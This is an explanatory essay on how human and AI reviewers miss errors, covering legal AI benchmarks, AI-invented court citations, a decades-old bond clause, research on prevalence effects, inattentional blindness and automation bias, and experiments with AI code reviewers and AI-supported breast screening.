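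In February 2025 Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published a comparison of AI tools with lawyers who didn't know they were taking part in a study. The lawyers scored 71% at extracting information from documents, and four AI tools scored 64% to 75%. At redlining (marking changes to a draft), the lawyers scored 80% and the two tools that took part scored 54% and 65%. Across the whole study, the tools were 6 to 80 times as fast as the lawyers, according to LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025). Vendors could withdraw from any task before publication, which may have made the tools look better than they were.

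All the tools could extract a contract's assignment clause, which had its own heading. When the task was to extract every disclaimer of warranties from a contract that had three, each tool found at least one, but none found them all. A reader can quickly confirm that an extracted clause is a disclaimer, but has to read the whole contract to check that none are missing.

AI tools have improved a lot since then. By October 2025, four AI products were more accurate than lawyers at legal research, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). *Better Bill GPT* (2025) tested how well people and AI models check law firms' invoices. Experienced lawyers correctly decided whether to approve an invoice at most 72% of the time, while the best model reached 92%. People took three to five minutes per invoice, at an average cost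 of $4.27, while the fastest model took 3.6 seconds and cost a few cents.

It is harder to test whether a reviewer notices risks that aren't on a list. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) presents a small model for Japanese law. The contracts it wrote from a sheet of agreed terms scored 83% on whether they carried out each term. When the model had to list a clause's risks for the client, it named only 24% of the points in the official commentary. The two scores measure different things, and a larger model might do better on both. But a reviewer has to think of the risks without anything like the drafter's sheet of terms.

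*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) tests AI models on contracts with thousands of planted flaws. An AI system generated the flaws, and three specialists in language processing, rather than lawyers, reviewed a quarter of them. Some of the flaws may therefore be discrepancies that a practising lawyer would ignore.

### Finding the relevant documents in a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents that are relevant to the other side's requests. A lawyer can usually judge whether a document is relevant in a few minutes, but it is much harder to know whether a search has missed any relevant documents.

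Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested full-text search with the lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit, who had just under 40,000 documents to search. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Legal assistants searched for matching words and revised each search until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron measured, the searches had found an average of 20%. The 20% is an upper limit, because the researchers looked for missed documents only in parts of the collection where they expected to find many.

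*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes document searches in a legal case about a train that had failed to stop. About 79% of the documents the searches returned were relevant, so the results looked good, but the lawyers couldn't see what was missing. One side's documents called the event an "accident" and the other's called it "the unfortunate incident", so a search for one term missed documents that used the other. Salton (1986) discusses remedies such as adding synonyms and related terms, but a broader search usually also returns more irrelevant documents for someone to read.

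The lawyers could have discovered the problem by sampling the documents that the search hadn't returned. Suppose 500 of the 40,000 documents are relevant, and the search finds 100 of them along with 27 irrelevant ones. About 1% of the remaining documents are then relevant, so a random sample of 299 would contain about three. That would suggest that about 400 relevant documents remain and that the search found about a fifth of the total. The 95% range for that share is about 8% to 55%, and even the upper end is well below the 75% that the lawyers wanted. Reading the sample would take about 14 hours at 21.5 documents an hour, the average pace of volunteer reviewers in a research project that Roitblat and colleagues describe.

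This assumes that the person reading the sample recognises a relevant document, and reviewers often disagree about that. When Verizon bought the telephone company MCI, 225 lawyers reviewed 1.6 million documents for the US Department of Justice. They worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months, and the review cost $13.6 million, or $8.50 per document. About two years later, Roitblat and colleagues had two teams of experienced reviewers re-review a random sample of 5,000 of the documents. Of the 488 that the original lawyers had marked as relevant, one team also marked 49% as relevant and the other 54%.

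The two teams agreed on 70% of the sample. That is little better than chance, since two teams marking documents as relevant at random, at the same rates, would have agreed on 61%. Barnett and Godjevac also found low agreement among seven groups of legal reviewers.

Roitblat and colleagues concluded that two computer systems were at least as good as the teams, partly because the systems agreed with the original review on 83% to 84% of documents, against 72% to 76% for the teams. Agreement is a poor measure here because a program that marked every document as irrelevant would have agreed with the original review on 90% of the sample. The systems also found 46% and 53% of the documents originally marked as relevant, about the same as the teams, and marked far fewer of the other documents as relevant. This is better evidence, though nobody knows how many of the original decisions were right.

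### Invented citations in court filings

Looking up a citation is one of the quickest checks in legal work, but some lawyers still don't do it. In the 2023 case Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They stood by the decisions when the court and the opposing lawyers questioned whether they existed, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

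The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a list of such cases. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) explains that the list mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations. It had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The list can't show how often courts and opposing lawyers miss an invented citation, just as the invented references found in research papers don't show how many others were missed.

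Penalties vary widely. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the list's 587 American entries involving lawyers as of October. Courts had imposed a professional sanction in 116 of them. The list gave a dollar amount for 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, including awards of legal costs. One federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. In New York, a federal judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

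Checking 30 citations at a minute each takes a lawyer half an hour, which costs $150 at $300 an hour. If the only risk were a typical fine of $3,000, checking would be worthwhile only when the chance of that fine was above 5%, and most lawyers probably consider their own risk much lower. If they could also be suspended or lose a client, checking would be worthwhile even at a lower risk. Software also makes checking cheaper. The non-profit Free Law Project offers developers a service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million real ones.

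Whether lawyers check a brief may depend more on how rushed they are than on how much work checking takes. In Delaware, none of the three lawyers responsible for a brief caught its invented citations before filing it. The judge fined two of them $3,000 but spared the third, who had received the brief at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

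The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for errors, but may also be relying on AI. In *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*, Amir (2026) reports that a judge removed the lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI.

Invented citations may be becoming less common. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, and mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline. Some of the decline could come from delays in finding cases. The list had 712 cases at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It now has 944 cases besides those in the four quarterly counts. If the quarterly figures go by decision date, Charlotin has added about 230 older decisions this year, and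 the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too.

A real citation can also be misleading. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new Florida rule requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Looking up a case confirms only that it exists. If it takes 20 minutes to read a decision closely enough to confirm what it supports, checking 30 decisions takes ten hours, compared with half an hour for looking them up. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that quotations in a filing were false and tried to correct it by deleting the quotation marks. The cases were real, but the filing still misdescribed them, and the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500.

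Hicks also describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, or conceded points unnecessarily. Lawyers can use databases to identify many decisions that are no longer good law, but only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice an unnecessary concession.

### A clause that took decades to fail

An opposing lawyer can expose a false citation within weeks, but a weakness in a contract may stay hidden for decades. For decades, lawyers copied a "pari passu" (Latin for "on equal footing") clause from one government bond to the next. The clause required the government to keep the bond equal in rank to its other debts.

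Suppose a government can't pay its debts and owes two creditors $100 each. One agrees to accept $30, and the other holds out for the full amount. On one reading of the clause, the government may pay the $30 as long as it doesn't legally rank the other creditor's bond lower. On another reading, it may not pay the $30 unless it also pays the $100. The wording didn't make clear which reading was right, but this hardly mattered while governments were paying everyone.

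Argentina defaulted in 2001 and later persuaded most of its creditors to accept new bonds worth much less. NML Capital, part of the hedge fund Elliott Management, refused. *Restructuring sovereign debt after NML v Argentina* (2017) explains that in 2012 American courts relied on one reading of the pari passu clause to bar Argentina from paying the holders of the new bonds unless it also paid NML. Argentina defaulted again in 2014. When it settled in April 2016, Elliott received around $2.4 billion, according to *Sovereign Debt Restructurings* (2017).

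The clause came from a 1994 agreement, so feedback on its wording took about 18 years. In that time, a lawyer could have approved the same wording in dozens of bonds without any sign of trouble. Its long use showed only that nobody had successfully tested the clause against Argentina.

Lawyers had one warning in 2000, when a Belgian court accepted a similar reading in a case that Elliott brought against Peru, which then paid. Gulati and Scott, who drew on more than 200 interviews for *The Three and a Half Minute Transaction* (2012), found that lawyers made almost no attempt to clarify the clause in the vast majority of later contracts. A review quoted by the bookseller Chicago Reference describes the contracts they studied as mostly clauses copied from earlier deals. According to *Boilerplate and Contract Interpretation* (2017), lawyers began to reword the clause to rule out the costly reading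 only after the Argentine case.

Each lawyer may have had little reason to act sooner, because an unusual clause could worry investors immediately, while the old one would probably cause no trouble until the lawyer had moved on. Gulati's *Innovation in Boilerplate Contracts* presents evidence from bonds issued between 1995 and 2004 that parties may adopt a standard term because it is standard, even if they would prefer another.

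### Standard forms

Copying also saves a lot of checking when both sides start from a form that specialists have already vetted. Their lawyers then need to read only the blanks and the changes, which software can highlight. Senior lawyers in the Onit study took about 43 minutes to review a contract. If checking the changes takes 8 minutes, each use of the form saves 35 minutes, and about 70 contracts make up for 40 hours spent vetting it. A good form can also come with an explanation of its clauses, as the Japanese model contracts used to test *XLaw-JP-27B* do. Their official commentary lets a company without a specialist lawyer read what a clause is for.

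A standard form reduces checking only if people leave its wording alone. AI can easily write fresh wording for every deal, but someone then has to check the new text in full, and no court has interpreted it. Even small edits can matter, because courts usually presume that parties choose their words carefully and so treat a change from the standard wording as a change in meaning. Choi, Gulati and Scott (2017), in *Variation in Boilerplate*, use sovereign bonds to ask whether such changes are deliberate or closer to random mutations. A court might look for a reason behind a change even if a lawyer made it by accident.

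A shared form also spreads any defect it contains. If 1,000 companies use the indemnity from the software contract without noticing the limit on liability, they all have the same gap in their protection. The other 999 will learn of the gap from the first lawsuit and can then correct their next contracts, but they can't change the ones they have already signed unless their suppliers agree.

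## Why human reviewers miss errors

Many of the errors that reviewers missed in the earlier examples were visible or easy to check. The line that wrote passwords to a log was there in the registration code, and anyone could have looked up the invented citations. Psychologists have studied this kind of miss for decades, mostly by asking people to find objects in pictures. Their results explain a good deal about why reviewers miss errors, although reading a contract differs from searching an X-ray.

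### Rare defects are easier to miss

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. According to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

People are more likely to miss targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted towards answering "no target" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't reliably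 change. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the true average is probably lower.

Experts can also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms from 50 women with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. About 1% of all the cases screened had cancer, and the radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed at work, and all six found seven of them, so the missed cancers were visible on the mammograms.

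The radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful in the laboratory. But a higher threshold for reporting cancer may not be the whole explanation. By the standard formula, that alone would have cut false alarms from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% at work, but the actual rate at work was 20%. The radiologists may also have been a little worse at recognising cancer during a normal day, though 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

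People are also more likely to miss a kind of target that rarely appears. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A reviewer of AI-written reports could therefore find defects every day and still overlook a figure in the wrong currency if that mistake occurs in only one report in a thousand.

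Laboratory figures may overstate the problem for reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and several recent experiments found no prevalence effect without such feedback. Most reviewers find out much later, if at all. But this is also true of radiologists who screen for cancer, and they still missed far more cancers at work than in the laboratory.

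### Attention on something else

*Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 2013 experiment in which Trafton Drew and colleagues asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules. The last set of scans contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. This failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task is called inattentional blindness.

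*The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether radiologists would notice a 9.1 cm breast mass, a real medical problem, rather than a gorilla, which they have no professional reason to look for. Of 50 radiologists searching for lung nodules, 66% missed the mass. Of 30 radiologists with a broader task, 3% missed it, according to the abstract in Physician's Weekly. The second group had a list of possible findings that included a breast mass, so the 3% shows how well people do when they know what might be there.

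Experience didn't protect the radiologists in that experiment, and it can even make reviewers more likely to miss things. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) blended a large gorilla into a fingerprint by thickening the print's ridges. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 professional fingerprint analysts did. The analysts were much better at matching prints, probably in part because they had learned to ignore ridge thickness. The groups were small, and the difference isn't statistically significant when counting only people who mentioned the gorilla before any follow-up questions.

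A heavier workload also makes people notice less. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which surgeons watched a video of an operation with a swab left at the edge of the picture. Of those who only watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who were also counting instrument movements. Hults and colleagues caution that many medical studies of this kind don't strictly prove inattentional blindness, because participants may have half expected something unusual.

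Document reviewers also concentrate on particular things. Someone checking every formula in a spreadsheet may not notice that the client asked about a different year. The code reviewers who weren't told to look for security problems were probably focused on other things too, since one sentence about security made such a difference.

### Long sessions

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved in steps, like a clock's second hand, and report the occasional double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement.

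Lapses of attention may matter less for reviewers than for people in vigilance experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those experiments watch for signals that quickly disappear, while a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A document also stays available, so a reviewer whose mind wanders can reread the page.

In 2016, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues published a trial of about 1.2 million women in English breast screening that tested whether fatigue causes missed cancers. Two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. In half of the batches, one of them read the cases in reverse order, so that the two would be tired at different points. This made no difference to the number of cancers they found. Radiologists may be able to stay focused over a normal batch, but the trial is little evidence about someone who reviews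 code for eight hours.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People may act on a wrong suggestion, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

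Physicians given error-free advice chose the right diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice was wrong in half of the cases. If the second group did as well as the first on the other half, they were right about 62% of the time when the advice was wrong.

Even those who received wrong advice were usually right, so they were not simply copying it. The trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap could come from correct advice helping the first group. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 health professionals that did include this baseline. In that experiment, correct AI advice made them much more accurate than they were without advice, and incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate.

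Experienced reviewers miss fewer errors, but they still miss many. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggested rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*.

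People also defer more when disagreeing takes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Reviewers may likewise accept flawed work if rejecting it means redoing part of it.

These experiments may not reflect what happens in a clinic. In a real-world randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, physicians' notes looked no different whether or not they had a chatbot's help, which is evidence against wholesale copying from the chatbot. But the analysis compared notes in general, so it can't show how often physicians would catch a serious error. People can also trust AI too little. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary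 Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well alone.

### What happens as AI improves

As an AI system's acceptance rate rises, its reviewers see fewer defects and have more reason to trust it. The next table applies the miss rates from Wolfe's 2005 experiment to 1,000 outputs.

| Acceptance rate | Defective outputs | Miss rate | Defects missed | Defects caught | Reviews per defect caught |
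|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 | 12 |
| 99% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 | 143 |

With the better system, reviewers miss nearly twice the share of defects, but the number of missed defects falls by four-fifths, so the client is much better off.

The remaining defects could also be harder to spot, because developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. If reviewers missed 60% of them, 6 would get through, which is still fewer than 16. The better system produces only 10 defective outputs, so it would do better even if reviewers missed them all. With a smaller improvement, to an acceptance rate of 95%, more than 16 defects would get through if reviewers missed more than 32% of them.

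People may also use a better system for more work. If they produced six times as many outputs at the 99% rate, 18 defects would get through, slightly more than before.

At GDPval's average of 109 minutes per review, catching one defect would take about 22 hours of review with the first system and 260 hours with the second. Most of the increase comes because defects are rarer, rather than because reviewers miss more of them. Even if the miss rate had stayed at 16%, each catch would have taken about 216 hours.

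### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 40% of defects, and their misses are independent, they both miss a given defect 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. But some defects are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the easier half of the defects and 70% of the harder half. Each still misses 40% overall, but the share that both miss is

(0.1² + 0.7²)/2 = 25%

In the worst case, both reviewers always miss the same 40% of defects and always catch the rest. The second reviewer then catches no additional defects, and the joint miss rate is 40%.

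Both reviewers are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), one laboratory experiment found that having two people search reduced this prevalence effect, and another found that it didn't. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has approved the work may also defer to that colleague, much as physicians defer to ChatGPT.

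Giving reviewers different tasks probably helps. In the experiment with the breast mass, two radiologists looking for lung nodules would both miss the mass 44% of the time, even if their misses were independent. If one of them had the broader task, both would miss it about 2% of the time. An AI system could also be the second reader, although it too misses certain kinds of errors.

### Estimating the defects nobody found

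The overlap between the defects two reviewers find gives an estimate of how many defects both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose two reviewers each find 60 defects in a long document, and 36 of these are the same. The second reviewer found 36 of the first reviewer's 60, or 60%. If that reviewer also found 60% of all the defects, there must be 100 in total:

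60 × 60/36 = 100

Together the reviewers found 60 + 60 − 36 = 84 different defects, so about 16 remain. The earlier estimate that one referee finds about 26% of the problems in a paper came from the same reasoning.

The method assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent. The table shows what happens when they aren't, for a document that really has 100 defects and reviewers who each miss 40%.

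| How the misses are related | Found by both | Found by either | Estimated total | Estimated to remain | Actually remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 84 | 100 | 16 | 16 |
| Half of the defects easy, half hard | 45 | 75 | 80 | 5 | 25 |
| Identical blind spots | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 40 |

When two reviewers share blind spots, the defects they find overlap more, so the estimate of how many remain is too low. If their blind spots are identical, they find the same defects and the estimate is zero, even if 40 remain. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum when both reviewers had the same training and instructions.

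The estimate will instead be far too high if one reviewer looks for security problems and the other for wrong calculations, because they will have few findings in common. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because two reviewers rarely report the same one. Someone has to remove them before calculating the estimate.

### Which remedies work

Telling reviewers what to look for is the best-supported way to reduce missed errors. It had a large effect on both the code reviewers and the radiologists, and it takes almost no effort. But it works only for problems that someone has already thought of.

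Asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to a short research review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). AI explanations also reduce it when they make checking easier than doing the task alone, but otherwise they can increase it. Reviewers can't work out every answer first without doing the whole job, but they can take a few minutes to estimate a spreadsheet's total before opening it, which could expose a large error.

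Seeded errors can improve reviewers' attention as well as measure it. Airports in many countries project images of fictitious weapons into bag scans, then tell the screener that the image was a test. Becker and colleagues tried a similar method with students searching for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, adding test images with feedback raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms.

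When students were looking for both T and O but the test images contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Seeded errors therefore need to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when nobody knows what those look like. Other experiments were also less favourable. An earlier version that used concentrated bursts of targets increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that breast screening with inserted test cases was no more sensitive than double screening.

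Seeding errors could still be an efficient way to catch more defects. Suppose a firm adds 100 defective outputs to the 1,000 from the better AI system, so that 10% of the combined batch is defective. If the miss rate fell from 30% to 16%, as in Wolfe's experiment, reviewers would catch 1.4 more of the 10 real defects, which is about 71 extra reviews for each. A full second review would take nearly 500 reviews for each extra defect caught, even with independent reviewers. This estimate leaves out the work of making and later removing the seeded errors, and it assumes that the laboratory miss rates apply.

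The evidence for smaller batches is weaker. The Chromium OS results favour small changes, but in an experiment that Becker and colleagues cite, splitting an image into two parts didn't reduce the prevalence effect. Splitting work into smaller pieces also makes defective pieces rarer. For example, if 10% of ten-page reports have a single wrong page, only 1% of all the pages are wrong.

There is little direct evidence that limiting how much reviewers have to check helps them catch more errors. The case of the surgeons who missed the swab suggests that people notice more when they have less to do at once, and a reviewer who must approve 20 documents by lunchtime can't read them properly. But more time alone may not be enough, since making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the prevalence effect in another experiment that Becker and colleagues cite.

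## AI systems as checkers

An AI system can give reviewers less to check by searching for defects and leaving people to confirm what it finds. Most reviewers missed the line in the registration code that wrote passwords to a log file. If an AI reviewer had pointed to that line, a programmer could have confirmed the problem in a minute.

Leike (2023) makes this argument about bugs in general in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while working at OpenAI, but adds that the AI might not find all of them. A person can check each of the critic's comments, but confirming that nothing else is wrong means searching the whole work again. False alarms also use up the time saved. If the critic makes ten comments on the registration code and each takes three minutes to check, the programmer spends half an hour on them and could have read all the code in that time.

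### Early experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise short summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. As the models grew, their ability to explain flaws didn't clearly catch up with their ability to tell good answers from bad ones. This gap matters because a person who is told only that an answer is flawed has nothing specific to confirm.

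In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to review code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of them than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than they did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false reports.

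CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated as flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem made the answer substantially worse. Without a critique, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. A person had to check about four flagged answers to find a bad one, compared with about 17 answers when there was no critique. Automation bias could explain some of the difference, since contractors may have lowered their ratings because they trusted a confident critique.

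### AI code reviewers in 2026

Newer AI reviewers still miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested review agents on 584 pull requests, each with a known defect that a reviewer could detect. The best agents missed about 67% of the defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist missed 91.9%. The best agents' miss rate is within the range for people in the seeded-error experiments, but people were not tested on these pull requests.

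*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) also measured false alarms. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later recheck. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests, and an effort setting controlled how much work they did.

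| Reviewer and effort | Wrong changes accepted | Good changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 67% | 6% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 47% | 6% | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 45% | 6% | 12 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 49% | 9% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 78% | 6% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku, high | 51% | 11% | 0.8 cents |

Suppose a project receives 1,000 such changes and one in six is wrong, about the share that Shen and colleagues calculate for Django. Opus at high effort would review them all for $120. It would reject about 91 of the 167 wrong changes and 48 of the good ones. A person could check those 139 rejections fairly quickly, because nearly all the rejections in the study came with a specific input or command that showed the problem. But about 76 of the 861 accepted changes would be wrong, or 9%, compared with 17% before the review. Reducing that share much further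 would mean reviewing the accepted changes too.

Some of the misses were failures of judgement. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted wrong changes 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the comments named the defect that made the change wrong. A team that read every comment as well as the verdict would see these warnings, but Shen and colleagues didn't count how many good changes attracted similar comments, so the extra work is hard to estimate.

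The reviewers may also have been right to let some of these defects pass. An AI system compared the stronger tests with the original requests and concluded that 32 of the 55 wrong changes failed on something the request didn't clearly require. Of the remaining 23, Opus at high effort accepted 8. That miss rate of 35% is lower than 45%, but still too high for Opus to be the only check.

### False alarms when defects are rare

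The share of an AI reviewer's rejections that are mistaken rises as defects become rarer. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. With a prompt that also asked for an explanation and a fix, 12% of rejections would be mistaken if 30% of the functions had defects, and 35% would be if 10% did. By the same arithmetic, about 85% would be mistaken if only 1% had defects.

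As an AI producer improves, a larger share of an AI checker's warnings can be false, even if the checker hasn't changed. People who find that most warnings are false may stop reading them carefully. Asking the checker only for a verdict reduced false alarms, but a person then has to work out what the supposed problem is.

### Errors that the code doesn't reveal

Code can look sensible and still break a rule that isn't stated in it. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions and had AI systems review each function five times without a specification. Claude found all five ordinary bugs, such as a loop that stopped too early, in every review.

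Claude was very uneven at catching bugs that broke the conventions of a particular field. It always noticed an insurance calculation that assumed 365 days in every year, probably because that looks suspicious to any programmer. But it always missed the error in a function that estimated interest rates along a straight line where bond markets use logarithms. In all five reviews, it raised a different concern and declared the calculation correct.

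Zietsman then gave four AI reviewers five more functions. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time. The other three never did, and Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. None of the four ever caught a violation of a medical coding rule about which codes can be a patient's main diagnosis. AI reviewers of scientific papers had similar trouble with the customs of a field.

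These experiments are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the idea, so the percentages don't carry over to ordinary code. Zietsman had to remove the functions' original descriptions, which stated the right convention, because the reviewer could simply compare the code with them. Giving the reviewer the relevant rules therefore seems like an easy improvement. A company's unpublished policies are the clearest case, since a model can't have learned them in training.

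AI reviewers can also make a bad document look better. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of files of instructions for AI agents working on a project. The AI reviewers raised only 3% to 4% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. One file included an instruction not to use an old folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer had flagged this, but an AI reviewer praised the file for including the instruction.

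### Checking every step

An AI review costs a few cents, so having AI check everything may seem sensible. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *SWE-VERIFIER* with coding agents that fix a bug in about 40 to 50 steps, such as opening a file or running a test. In the most thorough version, the agent proposed three options at each step and the same model chose one.

| How the agent's work was checked | MiniMax-M2.7: solved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: solved | Cost |
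|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.5% | 1.00× | 72.6% | 1.00× |
| Every step, by the same model | 75.3% | 3.35× | 72.7% | 3.99× |
| Every step, by a small model | 76.4% | 2.26× | 72.5% | 2.03× |
| Under 4% of steps, by a trained small model | 77.2% | 1.09× | 74.3% | 1.13× |

Checking every step at least doubled the cost and barely improved the results. In the last row, a small model scored each proposed step and asked for alternatives only when the score was low. The gains of about 1.7 percentage points are not much larger than the variation between runs, and the costs exclude running the small model. If the gains are real, each additional solved task costs as much as five to eight ordinary runs, which is worth paying if a programmer would otherwise have to fix the bug.

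Zou and colleagues also had the MiniMax agent make three complete attempts at each task. At least one attempt was right for 82.2% of the tasks, but when the model had to choose one of the three, it solved only 75.9%. That was barely more than it solved with a single attempt, and it cost 3.5 times as much. The earlier formula for unlimited retries assumes that someone can recognise a success. The model usually couldn't, so most of the potential benefit was lost.

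### AI in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI-supported checking on a much larger scale, and it followed women for long enough to discover many of the missed cancers. It randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, a risk score in the AI group determined whether one radiologist or two would read the mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas.

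| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Miss rate | 19.5% | 26.2% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% with AI-supported mammography screening, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, compare the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. They report that the difference could be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more of these cancers with AI support. The trial met its goal of showing that AI support wouldn't increase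 them by more than 20%.

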